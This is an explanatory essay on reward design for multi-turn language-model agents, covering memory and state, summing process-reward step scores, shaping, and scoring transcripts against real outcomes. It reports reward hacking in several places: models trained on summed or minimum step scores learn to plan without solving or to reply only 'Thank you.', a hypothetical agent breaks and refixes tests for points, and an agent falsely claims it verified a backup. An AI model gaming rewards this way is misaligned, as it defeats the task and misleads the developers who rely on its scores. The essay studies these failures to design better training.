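(A second table in the paper gives slightly different figures for the first row: 93.5, 2.3 and 0.1.)

Showing the current board while keeping the full history (the second row) accounts for about three quarters of the improvement on Sokoban and three fifths on Futoshiki. Removing the history adds the rest, which is still 19 percentage points on Sokoban and 31 on Futoshiki. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out the board from a list of moves, and an agent that can look at its files or its database doesn't face that difficulty in the same form.

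Yuan and Xie also had the model name its next move without reasoning first, because a model that reasons tends to track future boards in its own text, which would make the comparison less clear. Most current agents reason before they act, so the gap may be smaller for them.

Their theoretical result supports the same conclusion. It bounds how far training falls short of the best policy, and the bound depends on how well the current policy covers the situations that the best policy reaches. The number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of steps if each history counts as a separate situation, but it may grow much more slowly if each board counts as one. Errors in predicting the state add a further term of $2H^3\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the largest chance of predicting the next state wrongly. For 100 steps and one error in 10,000, this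 term is 200, twice the largest total reward that the theorem's assumptions allow. The bound is then too loose to guarantee anything, though actual performance could be much better. A useful guarantee for long runs therefore requires either a very accurate state predictor or an environment that reports its state directly.

### What a compact state leaves out

The puzzles suit this approach because they have a known *sufficient state*. The current board determines which moves are legal, where they lead and whether the puzzle is solved, regardless of how the player reached it.

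Yuan and Xie acknowledge that a shorter history doesn't automatically have this property. Any two histories with the same compact state must give the same chances of each next state and each reward after any action. The invoice summary fails this test because it is the same before and after the first invoice goes out, even though sending an invoice leads to success the first time and failure after that.

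For coding agents, they suggest a state made up of the current code and the relevant logs. This is enough if the reward depends only on whether the final code passes its tests. But reading a file doesn't change the code, so this state is enough for a rule against opening a file of customer records only if the logs record which files the agent opened.

A state can also omit how often something happened. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo et al., 2026) defines the state as the set of distinct observations so far and penalises any action that returns an observation already in the set. The penalty is meant to discourage agents from repeating a failed action until they run out of steps. But if an agent sends an invoice twice and the mail tool replies "invoice sent" both times, the set is the same as if the agent had sent it once, and a final check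 based only on the set can't distinguish the two cases.

If the state is the full history, Alice can reward anything the transcript records, but the agent seldom or never sees the same state twice, so learning depends heavily on how well the model generalises. With a compact state, what the agent learns on one run carries over to others, because many runs pass through the same states. But Alice then can't specify tasks that depend on what the state omits.

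She can often keep most of both advantages by adding only the memory her task needs. If she wants the lock opened with at most one reset, for example, it is enough to add a yes-or-no record of past resets to the position. This gives twenty states instead of ten, which is still far fewer than the number of histories.

This works when Alice knows in advance what will matter. Someone who uses an assistant over several weeks may ask on Friday about a remark made on Monday. *KVMem* notes that a lossy summary cannot be guaranteed to preserve everything an agent will need unless it is clear during compaction what will be relevant later. A larger summary lowers the risk but takes up more of the context that compaction was meant to free.

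### Letting the reward shape the memory

Instead of choosing the compact state herself, Alice could have the agent learn one. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, study environments in which both rewards and observations may depend on the entire history. Their agent has an internal state $S_t$. At each step, one rule, $\nu$, updates this state from its previous value, the last action $A_{t-1}$ and the new observation $O_t$. A second rule, $\phi$, chooses the next action from the internal state alone:

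$$S_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t), \qquad A_t \sim \phi(\cdot \mid S_t).$$

Earlier methods either fixed the update rule or trained it to predict future observations. Kar and colleagues train both rules to increase the total reward. Their main theorem gives the direction of improvement as

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_{t:H}\,\big(\nabla \log \nu(S_t \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t) + \nabla \log \phi(A_t \mid S_t)\big)\right],$$

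where $R_{t:H}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of the run. An update to the memory thus receives credit in the same way as an action, according to the rewards that follow it. Training a summary on the final score, as Li and colleagues do, follows much the same principle, with a paragraph of text as the internal state.

If the internal state can hold the full history, the agent loses nothing, because it can imitate any policy that reads all of it. If the state is smaller, the agent has to learn what to keep. One yes-or-no value is enough to record whether it has sent the invoice, provided the agent learns to change the value when it sends the invoice and to act on the value later.

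The need to learn both shows what the paper's guarantee leaves open. Kar and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the reward to first order, which need not be the best solution. Take an agent whose one-bit memory starts at random. Let $a$ measure how strongly the memory records whether the agent has sent the invoice, and $b$ how strongly the agent acts on the memory, each from 0 to 0.5. In a symmetrical version of the problem, the chance of sending exactly one invoice works out as

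$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2ab.$$

At $a = b = 0$, the agent succeeds half the time, and changing either number alone makes no difference, because the memory helps only if the agent both records the fact and consults it later. The gradient there is therefore zero, although $a = b = 0.5$ would give certain success. (This too is derived here, not taken from the paper.) Sampling noise will usually push training off such a point, but progress is slow at first. A language model starts with an advantage because it already tends to include important events in a summary and to rely on what it reads there.

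Kar and colleagues tested their method on five small control problems, including a maze in which different places look the same and a pole-balancing task in which the agent observes speeds but not positions. On all five, it did better than two methods that learn their states by prediction. These experiments support training the memory for reward, but they involve small networks and no language models. In the language-model experiments of Jiang and colleagues, training with only the final reward gave success rates of 58.2% on the search questions and 46.8% on the software bugs. Adding only the signal about the summary changed these to 56.7% and 47.9%, and adding only the signal about the later actions changed them to 60.3% and 47.1%. Adding both signals raised them to 62.8% and 51.1%, which fits the idea that an agent has to learn to use its memory as well as to fill it.

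The rewards used in training also affect what an agent learns to remember. If the grader checks only that the customer received an invoice, a duplicate doesn't lower the reward, and the agent has no incentive to record that it sent the first one. When Alice later deploys the agent on a job where duplicates matter, it may lack a fact it needs because it never learned to record it.

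## Whether scores for single steps can be added up

An agent that works for hours and then receives a reward of 0 or 1 gets little information about which steps mattered. Developers can supply more with a *process reward model*, which scores intermediate steps, such as the lines of a proof or an agent's tool calls. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the reward for step $k$ as $R_k(x, y_{\le \tau_k})$, placed on the step's last token $\tau_k$. Training then maximises the expected sum of these rewards.

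Adding up one number per position failed on the XOR task, which requires using A and B once each. But a step score can take earlier steps into account, because $y_{\le \tau_k}$ is all the text up to the end of the step. Whether adding up step scores works therefore depends on what they measure.

### Where step scores come from

People originally scored the steps. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues had human checkers mark each step of model-written mathematics solutions as right or wrong, and trained a verifier to predict the marks. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% over a verifier trained only on final answers.

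Human marks are expensive, so later projects estimated step scores by sampling. They cut a solution off after a step, had a model finish it several times, and scored the step by the fraction of continuations that reached the right answer. If six of eight did, the step scored 0.75. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains a verifier to predict these fractions instead of the 0 or 1 that a human would assign. *AutoPSV* (2024) avoids most of the sampling. It first trains a verifier on final answers, so the verifier's score for a partial solution estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly. It then labels each step by how much that estimate changes.

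A human label records whether a step is correct, while a sampled percentage estimates how likely the solution is to succeed from that step. The two can differ because a correct step may not lead to a solution.

It is also possible to do without a separate scoring model, by comparing two language models. If $\pi^*$ is a model after preference training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, each token $y_t$ gets the score

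$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

which is positive if training made the token more likely. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, use a small trained model in this way to find the most informative 30% of tokens, and then train a larger model on those alone.

### Any final score can be split into step scores

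Let $h_0$ be the prompt, $h_t$ the full transcript after $t$ steps, and $h_T$ the finished response. Pick any policy $\mu$, and let $V(h_t)$ be the expected final score if $\mu$ takes over at $h_t$. For a finished response there is nothing left to write, so $V(h_T) = R$. Now reward each step with the change in expected score:

$$r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1}).$$

When these rewards are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the sum collapses like a telescope:

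$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = V(h_T) - V(h_0) = R - V(h_0).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it shifts all responses to that prompt by the same amount. Adding $V(h_0)$ to the first step's reward makes the sum equal $R$ exactly. Each $r_t$ depends only on the history before and after one step, so it is a Markov reward on full histories. Any whole-response reward can therefore be split into step rewards, so scoring steps does not, in principle, limit which rewards can be expressed.

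For example, suppose that in the XOR task $\mu$ starts with A or B equally often, follows A with B 80% of the time, and follows B with A 40% of the time. Then $V$ is 0.6 at the prompt, 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B.

| Response | First token | Second token | Total | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| BA | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| AA | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| BB | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

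A model that starts with B loses 0.2, because this $\mu$ usually continues badly from there, but the model regains the full 0.2 if it then writes A.

The proof works for any function $V$ of the history that equals the true score on finished responses, even if $V$ is inaccurate before then. If a process reward model overrates a half-finished solution, one step gets too much reward, and later steps lose the same amount in total. This protection is lost if the final value also comes from the model rather than from a check of the answer.

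Yang and colleagues assume that a response's reward is a sum of token rewards, and call the assumption mild. This can be proved when the state is the full text, and their log-ratio scores are another example of the same telescoping sum. Suppose that in the XOR task $\beta = 1$ and the reference model writes all four responses equally often. The best policy under the KL penalty then chooses each first token half the time and gets the second right about 73% of the time. The first token scores 0, a right second token about 0.38, and a wrong one about −0.62. The gap between a right and a wrong second token is 1, the same as the gap between the final scores.

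Wu, Liang and colleagues go further in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) by taking the scores from the model they are still training. They argue that any language model is optimal for some reward function. That seems right, but the function may not be the one the developer intends, and a model that has drifted in a bad direction would score that drift as progress. Wu and colleagues keep the outcome reward in the update, which can correct for this. They report 12.9% higher test accuracy than with GRPO.

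### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement-learning researchers have known this trick since 1999, when Ng, Harada and Russell published it as *potential-based shaping*. A designer assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough measure of progress, and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the existing reward. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, restate the theorem: every policy that is optimal with the extra term is optimal without it, and vice versa. They have a language model write the progress function as Python code and use it to train simulated robot arms.

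In an undiscounted run that stops after $T$ steps, the extra terms add up to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. All policies share the starting potential. If the final potential is also the same for every way of ending (usually zero), every policy's total changes by the same amount, so shaping preserves the entire ranking of policies, not only the optimum. The rewards in the XOR table are shaping of this kind. They keep the true score at the end and use $V$ as the potential until the run ends and 0 afterwards, so the last step earns $R - V(h_{T-1})$, as before.

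This is easy to break by accident. Suppose a coding agent starts with 4 of 10 tests passing, and the developer gives one point for each newly passing test but subtracts nothing when a test stops passing. An agent that fixes the other six tests scores 6, but one that then breaks those six and fixes them again scores 12. If the developer also subtracts a point each time a test stops passing, both agents score 6.

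### Adding up judgments of correctness

Many process reward models judge whether a step is correct rather than estimate the chance of success, and people tend to read the scores that way even when they mean something else. Suppose such a model scores a three-step proof 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a two-step proof 0.9 and 0.9. The last step of the longer proof is almost certainly wrong, so the proof is broken, but its scores add up to 1.9, which is higher than the sound proof's 1.8.

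Two simple repairs rank this pair of proofs correctly but fail on some others. The first is to average the step scores, which gives the broken proof 0.63 and the sound one 0.9. But a proof with nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 averages 0.82, which beats a sound proof whose steps all score 0.8. The second is to subtract 0.5 from each score before adding, so that bad steps lower the total. This gives the broken proof 0.4 and the sound one 0.8, but if the broken proof had five good steps before the bad one, its total would be 1.6, again higher than the sound proof's.

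The minimum gives 0.1 for the broken proof and 0.9 for the sound one. The product gives 0.081 and 0.81. Both match the idea that a chain of reasoning is no better than its links, but neither is a sum of scores that ignore earlier steps. To see why, compare two models that write two-step proofs with steps scoring 0.9 or 0.1:

- The first model writes two good steps half the time and two bad steps the other half.
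- The second model always writes one good step and one bad step, in either order equally often.

In both models, half of the first steps and half of the second steps are good, so any sum of one number per step gives the two models the same average. This is the XOR argument with good and bad in place of A and B. But the minimum of the two step scores averages 0.5 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, and their product averages 0.41 and 0.09.

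Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Adding up the logarithms of the step scores ranks finished proofs exactly as the product does, but it can rank models differently. If one model always writes proofs with a product of 0.3, and another writes proofs with a product of 0.81 half the time and 0.01 otherwise, the second has the higher average product (0.41 against 0.3) but the lower average logarithm (about −2.4 against −1.2).

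A sum can reproduce the minimum if the state includes the lowest score so far. Write $c_t$ for the correctness score of step $t$, start with $m_0 = 1$, and set

$$m_t = \min(m_{t-1}, c_t), \qquad r_t = m_t - m_{t-1}.$$

The rewards for the broken proof are now −0.1, 0 and −0.8, which total −0.9. The rewards for the sound proof are −0.1 and 0, which total −0.1. Adding 1 to each total gives the minimum. This method requires remembering only one number, $m_t$, and for a language model the text so far already determines it. The same method works for the product, with the running product in place of $m_t$.

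The minimum may still be the wrong target. If a model writes a wrong step, notices, and corrects it, the minimum stays low even though the chance of success recovers. The minimum suits exploratory reasoning less well than it suits rules that nobody may break even once, such as checking a customer's identity before revealing her details.

### What happened when models trained on the sum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared training with the sum of the step scores to training with the minimum. They noticed that when people use a process reward model to choose the best of many finished answers, they usually rank the answers by their lowest step score, but reinforcement learning adds the scores.

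They trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. They then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Some runs used only the step scores, some used only a check of the final answer, and some combined the step scores with known answers for a tenth of the problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average accuracy on five benchmarks was, in per cent:

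| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 |
| Final answers only | 48.3 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |
| Step scores, sum, with or without those answers (at training step 80) | about 30 |

Both training runs that summed the step scores collapsed at training step 25. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a response has three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The planning steps score well, so summing the scores makes planning more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely. The easiest way to raise the total is to plan and never solve anything. This happened even though their process reward model gave wrong steps negative scores, as subtracting 0.5 would.

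The comparison can't separate the effect of the bad ranking from that of a second problem. According to the paper, a sum also grows with the number of steps, which makes the training signal larger and less stable. On one model, combining both kinds of reward beat rewarding final answers alone by 5 points, but 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, the AMC23 competition problems. On the other two models the lead was smaller (3.8 and 2.7 points) but depended less on that benchmark.

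Using the lowest step score as the reward also failed eventually when training relied on step scores alone. Around training step 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the model had learned to reply "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without access to later steps, and a polite remark contains no error. A response with no bad steps therefore gets a high minimum score, even if it doesn't solve the problem. Using known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this.

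Cheng and colleagues' implementation differs from the running minimum in a way that may matter, because it can give a weaker step more credit than a better one. They wait until the response is finished and then move nearly all the reward onto its worst step. Each step's credit is the sum of the rewards from that step on. Suppose the worst score so far is 0.5. If the next step scores 0.9, the worst step is already in the past, so the new step's credit is 0. If it scores 0.4, it becomes the worst step and its credit is 0.4. The smoothed formula they run has the same problem, with credits of about 0.02 for the better step and 0.29 for the weaker one. The running minimum gives 0 for the better step and −0.1 for the weaker one. (This calculation follows from their definitions but is not in the paper.) The problem arises only for steps with positive scores. After a mistake with a negative score,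 a worse mistake gets negative credit and a correct step gets none, so the better step gets more credit, as it should.

### Adding up chances of success

Sampled percentages measure progress, so it may seem safe to add them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it isn't. In their counterexample an agent first chooses between two rooms and then picks one of two actions. Only the second choice earns a reward:

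- in room b, the actions earn 1 and 0;
- in room c, they earn 2/3 and 1/2.

The best plan is to enter b and earn 1. Suppose $\mu$ is a poor policy that picks the worse action in either room, and we score every choice by the reward $\mu$ would then collect.

| Plan | Sum of expected scores | Sum of changes in expected score | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter b, take the better action | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
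| Enter c, take the better action | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

Adding the expected scores makes room c look better because it counts the half point that $\mu$ would collect there twice, once on entering and again as part of the 2/3, whereas adding only the changes in expected score counts it once. Jia and colleagues conclude that the common practice of using expected scores as rewards is theoretically incorrect.

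The alternative is the *advantage*, the expected score after an action minus the expected score before it. When the action alone determines the next state, as in single-turn text, this equals the $V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1})$ in the telescoping proof. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues had proposed it for language models in their 2024 paper *Rewarding Progress*. Jia and colleagues describe that paper's method as sampling continuations from a chosen policy $\mu$, fitting a model to the resulting advantages, and training on that model's output. They also support the method in theory by showing that the total advantage of any policy equals its true value minus the value of $\mu$, so the ranking of all policies is unchanged.

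For agents this holds only on average. When a tool returns something random, the advantage of calling it is an average over what it might return, so the advantages in a particular run may not add up to that run's score. If each step is instead scored by the change in expected score after the tool has replied, the sum is exact again, but the agent gets credit for luck.

The theorem allows any $\mu$, but some choices are useless in practice. The expected score stays near zero if $\mu$ almost never solves a problem, and near one if $\mu$ solves nearly every problem from any point. In both cases, no step seems to matter.

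### Whether step scores make learning easier

Telescoped rewards add up to the same total, but they can help a model learn the same task faster. Many algorithms weight each step by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. For telescoping rewards this sum is $R - V(h_{t-1})$, the final score minus a number that was fixed before the step. Subtracting that number, like subtracting the group average, affects only the noise. An algorithm can instead weight a step by its own reward alone. This removes the noise from later steps, but it gives the right update on average only if $V$ describes the model in training.

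Jia and colleagues give a surprisingly negative answer for learning from a fixed dataset. They suppose that every run comes with only its total score, and fit a step reward $\hat r$ whose sums match the totals. If a policy $\pi$ has true value $J(\pi)$ and value $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ under the fitted reward, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

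Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of runs and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage measure $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes that action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data does. Learning from step scores needs the same kind of coverage, so outcome data is statistically no worse than step scores, apart from factors that grow polynomially with $H$.

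Surprisingly, $C$ refers to single steps, not entire runs. Suppose a run has 20 steps with two actions each, the data came from random choices, and the state is just the step number. A policy that always picks the same action takes it twice as often as the data does, so $C = 2$. But it produces its one complete run $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as often as the data does.

For text, this advantage mostly vanishes. If the state is the whole history, the last state contains the entire run, so $C$ is also about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level training. The bound still doesn't favour step scores, but it is too weak to tell us much about either method. The theorem also assumes that the totals are sums of some step reward in $\mathcal{R}$. If $\mathcal{R}$ contained only rewards for positions, no amount of data on the XOR task would produce a good fit.

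The result for fixed datasets doesn't extend in general to a learner that has to find good behaviour by exploring. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem with known dynamics in which the reward depends on $d$ features. If each step is scored, existing algorithms need a number of runs that grows roughly as $d^2$, but if only the total is given, any algorithm needs a number exponential in $d$. This is a worst case, and the paper also gives an algorithm for outcome scores that is efficient whenever a single data distribution could cover everything the candidate policies might do. A language-model agent does explore, although its pretraining means that it doesn't start from nothing.

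### Partial credit over many turns

Exploration is hardest in long tasks. If a task has 20 parts and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes all 20 about once in a million attempts. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculate how strong the training signal is relative to its noise. With $n$ parts and success probability $p$ for each, a single final score gives a ratio proportional to $p^{n/2}$, or 1/1,024 in this example. Scoring the run by the fraction of parts completed gives a ratio proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, about 0.22. (Both leave out constant factors.)

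The method extracts a list of intermediate results from a reference solution. Each segment of the model's attempt earns one point for each new result on the list that it reaches. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching every result on the list, so a model that finds a shorter route loses no points. The segment rewards add up to the number of results reached by the end.

Fu and colleagues tested this on tasks that included a series of independent arithmetic puzzles and a series of matrix operations, one per turn, in which each operation needed the result of the previous one. As the tasks grew longer, GRPO with a final score needed exponentially more attempts. Their method learned faster, and the difference grew with task length. It also made progress on mathematics problems that the model almost never solved at the start, while training on the final score made none.

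Here the telescoping rewards do change the objective. Strict potential-based shaping would cancel a failed run's points at the end, so every attempt at a problem that none solves would again get the same total. Fu and colleagues let failed runs keep their points. They prove that the optimal policies stay the same, provided that some policy always reaches the goal. The ranking of imperfect policies can change, though. With ten results on the list, a model that solves the task half the time and otherwise gets nowhere averages 5 points, while one that always reaches nine results but never finishes gets 9. A developer who uses partial credit to get training started can switch to the final score once successes become common.

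The method also assumes that progress is never lost. This is reasonable for a proof, since a lemma stays proved, but an agent that works on live files can delete what it built earlier. Its progress measure must therefore be able to fall, and computing it requires checking the current files, not only a record of past achievements.

Developers seem cautious about adding step scores. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, and Wu and colleagues cite the same report on how unreliable automatic step labels are. The compaction method behind GLM-5.2 relies on one final score per run. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* uses its scores for single actions only to choose what the agent does next and does not add them up over a run.

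## Whether a score of the transcript can stand for an outcome in the world

An agent copies a customer's photos to a backup server, and the server replies "done". One time in ten, the server loses the files without reporting an error. The transcript is the same whether the photos are safe or lost, so any score computed from it is the same for failed and successful runs.

Alice wants her photos to be safe, but nobody can tell from the transcript whether a run succeeded, so no score of the transcript can express what she wants for a single run. Training, however, compares policies by their average scores, and those averages can be right even if the score doesn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

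### Replacing the outcome with its expected value

Let safe photos be worth 1 and lost photos 0. Alice can score the transcript above at 0.9, the chance that the photos are safe given that transcript. Among runs with this transcript, the score is then 0.1 too low in nine out of ten and 0.9 too high in the other one, so the errors average to zero.

The agent can also read the copy back. If the files are there, the score is 1. If they are missing and the agent copies them again without a second check, the score is 0.9. A policy that checks once and recopies when necessary averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is also its real success rate. Alice's score therefore correctly ranks it above a policy that never checks.

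In general, write $h$ for the finished transcript, $w$ for everything that happens in the world, and $u(w)$ for how much Alice values it. Let the score be the expected value given the transcript:

$$r(h) = \mathbb{E}[u(w) \mid h] = \sum_w P(w \mid h)\,u(w).$$

The average score of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(h)] = \sum_h P_\pi(h) \sum_w P(w \mid h)\,u(w) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(w)].$$

Every policy has the same expected score as expected utility, so the two rank all policies identically, including those that sample.

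The proof depends on being able to write $P(w \mid h)$ without mentioning $\pi$. Alice has to fix the score before training, so the chance of each outcome given a transcript can't depend on which policy wrote it. To see that it doesn't, split the joint probability into two factors:

$$P_\pi(h, w) = \Big[\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\Big]\, q(h, w).$$

The bracket is the probability that the agent takes the recorded actions $a_t$, each given the transcript up to that point. The factor $q(h,w)$ contains everything the environment contributes, such as the chance that the server loses a file. The bracket does not depend on $w$, so it cancels when we divide by the total probability of $h$.

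The agent therefore can't raise its score with a false claim. If it writes "I have verified the backup" without reading the files back, the score stays at 0.9, because the claim doesn't change what the server did. (If the customer believes the claim and deletes the originals, the correct score may fall.) The score is also less noisy than the outcome, because the same unverified transcript gets 0.9 every time instead of 1 on most runs and 0 on the rest. If Alice knew $r$, she would do better to train on it than on the outcome.

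*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) makes a version of this argument for human raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters' reactions depend on an internal state, such as frustration or growing confidence in a text, that changes as they read. The paper proves (Lemma 1) that replacing this state with its probability distribution given the visible history leaves the expected total reward of every policy unchanged. In the paper's model, the hidden state never affects what the agent sees next, whereas a lost backup changes what the agent finds if it looks. The factorisation above allows the hidden state to affect what the agent sees, because $q(h,w)$ can include any such effect.

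### What the proof requires

The environment has to be fixed, meaning that $q$ is the same on every run. It can include any amount of randomness, as long as the probabilities don't change between runs.

The transcript must also record every action that affects the world. Suppose the agent can choose a fast transfer that works 60% of the time or a careful one that always works, and the transcript contains only the word "copied" either way. The chance of success given "copied" is then 0.6 for a policy that always uses the fast transfer and 1 for a policy that never does, so no fixed score is right for both. Shortening the agent's context by compaction doesn't cause this problem as long as Alice scores the full log.

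The record can omit private reasoning that affects the world only through recorded actions. The bracket then becomes a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to those actions, but it is the same for every $w$, so it still cancels.

The argument can fail when the outcome also depends on other copies of the model. Suppose two copies that can't communicate each decide whether to take on a job that exactly one of them should do. A policy that takes the job with probability $p$ succeeds with probability $2p(1-p)$. Each transcript contains only one copy's decision. If that copy took the job, the chance of success is the chance that the other copy declined, $1-p$, which depends on the policy. As with the coin toss, scores for single transcripts can't make $p = 0.5$ the only best choice, but a score for both transcripts together can.

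The same problem arises when an agent leaves notes for later runs of the same policy, because the value of a note depends on whether those runs will read it. Alice can score the whole series of runs as one long run, but then she has far fewer complete examples to train on.

The argument also assumes that Alice wants to maximise an expected value. If she wants a success rate of at least 90% and doesn't care how far above that the agent gets, scores for single runs fail for a different reason.

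### One transcript in two environments

An agent has to get an urgent warning to a building's manager, and can either send an email or leave a voicemail. At one company, the manager sees 80% of such emails in time. At another, a spam filter lets only 30% through. Voicemail works half the time at both. If the agent sends an email, the transcript at either company contains the same request, the same action and the same reply, "sent".

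| | Email succeeds | Voicemail succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Second company | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Even mixture of the two | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The email transcript must score higher than the voicemail transcript at the first company and lower at the second, so no single way of scoring the transcripts works for both. Putting the full history into the state removes the Markov limit for single-turn text, but it does not help when the histories are identical.

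How much harm this does depends on how Alice uses the score. If runs come equally from both companies, she can use the figures in the last row, and the agent will learn to send emails. It will succeed 55% of the time, which is the best an agent can do if it can't tell the companies apart. Training on the score therefore produces the best available policy, even though the score ranks the two actions wrongly at one of the companies.

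Email is the better choice whenever more than 40% of runs come from the first company. But if Alice trains the agent mostly at the first company and then deploys it only at the second, it succeeds 30% of the time when it could have succeeded 50% of the time. Rewarding the agent when the manager got the warning would have taught it the same habit of sending emails in the same training runs. However, Alice can use that reward to train the agent correctly at the second company, whereas the old transcript score would train it to send emails again.

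Abel and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Markov rewards in their Theorem 4.7. Their example uses two environments with the same states and actions. After its first step, the agent is equally likely to be in room 1 or room 2. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent in its room and action 2 moves it to the other. The second environment swaps these effects. Alice wants the agent to take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2.

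In the first environment, this behaviour brings the agent to room 1 and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2 expresses the task. In the second, it brings the agent to room 2 and keeps it there, so the signs have to be reversed. Therefore, no single reward function based only on which room the agent is in expresses the task in both environments.

The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. Abel and colleagues write that they suspect similar cases exist when the reward can also depend on the action. Their own example is not such a case, because giving 1 for each desired action expresses the task in both environments. But the suspicion is right for rankings of policies, as another example shows. (Both points are derived here.) A shop's agent handles one request, either a refund or an exchange. Alice ranks a policy that handles both types correctly first,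 a policy that handles neither correctly last, and the two policies that get only one type right level with each other. Let $x$ be the extra reward for handling a refund correctly and $y$ the extra reward for an exchange. If a fraction $p$ of requests are refunds, the tie requires

$$p\,x = (1-p)\,y.$$

In a shop where 90% of requests are refunds, $y$ must be nine times $x$, and in one where 10% are refunds, $x$ must be nine times $y$. Only $x = y = 0$ satisfies both conditions, and then all four policies tie.

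When Alice can list the possible environments, she can still use Abel and colleagues' linear-programming method by combining the inequalities from every environment. The time needed still grows polynomially with their size, but a company's computer system is so large that this helps little.

### Tasks about what remains possible

Some instructions concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. "You should always be able to return to the start state" requires the agent to keep a way back open, even if it never goes back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*. They define a modal reward $R^{\Diamond}(s, a, T)$ that depends on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the rule $T$ that gives the chance of each next state. The reward includes $T$ because $T$ determines which states the agent can still reach.

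Their Theorem 3 shows that an ordinary Markov reward can reproduce the modal one exactly in any one environment, because $T$ is fixed there. It also shows that no ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment unless the modal reward is *vacuous*, meaning that some ordinary reward gives the same ranking as the modal one whatever $T$ is. This second claim follows directly from the definition of vacuous, so the theorem's practical importance depends on whether useful instructions correspond to non-vacuous modal rewards, which examples have to establish.

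"Stay able to undo this" is an example for a language-model agent. Suppose the agent deletes a folder on two computers, only one of which has nightly backups. The commands and replies are identical, but the user could recover the folder only on the computer with backups. In the email example, someone could find out afterwards whether the manager got the warning. Here the remaining working files are the same on both computers, so a final-state checker that reads only those files will miss the difference too.

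Alice could write one reward for each computer, with a penalty for deletion only where there is no backup. Skalse and Abate don't think this is good enough, because writing the reward for "able to return to the start state" would mean listing every state from which the agent can get back. That requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and they objected to relying on tree-shaped environments for the same reason. This objection is weaker for training sandboxes than for real computers. A developer who built the sandbox knows whether it has backups, but she may know nothing about the computer on which a customer later runs the agent.

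Skalse and Abate also explain why a developer might prefer a modal instruction. A developer who trains an agent in a simulation could tell it never to enter an unsafe state, or never to enter a state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one. If the simulation slightly understates the risks, the second, modal instruction leaves a margin for error.

They sketch a method for learning such tasks but didn't implement it. While the agent learns its main task, it also learns to estimate how well it could do side tasks from each state, such as getting back to the start. The main reward depends on these estimates, so it can, for example, shrink to zero in states with no way back. A grader could do something similar for the deleted folder by trying to restore it after each run. The rule "penalise the agent if the restore fails" is the same on every computer, but its result depends on the computer.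 This is consistent with Theorem 3, because the attempt gives the grader information about $T$ that isn't available to an ordinary reward.

### When context identifies the environment

Someone might object that real environments seldom look exactly alike, since the system prompt may name the company or a directory listing may include a folder of backups. If the transcript identifies the environment, Alice doesn't need a separate reward for each company. Because $r(h)$ takes account of everything in the transcript $h$, it can give the email 0.8 in the first company and 0.3 in the second.

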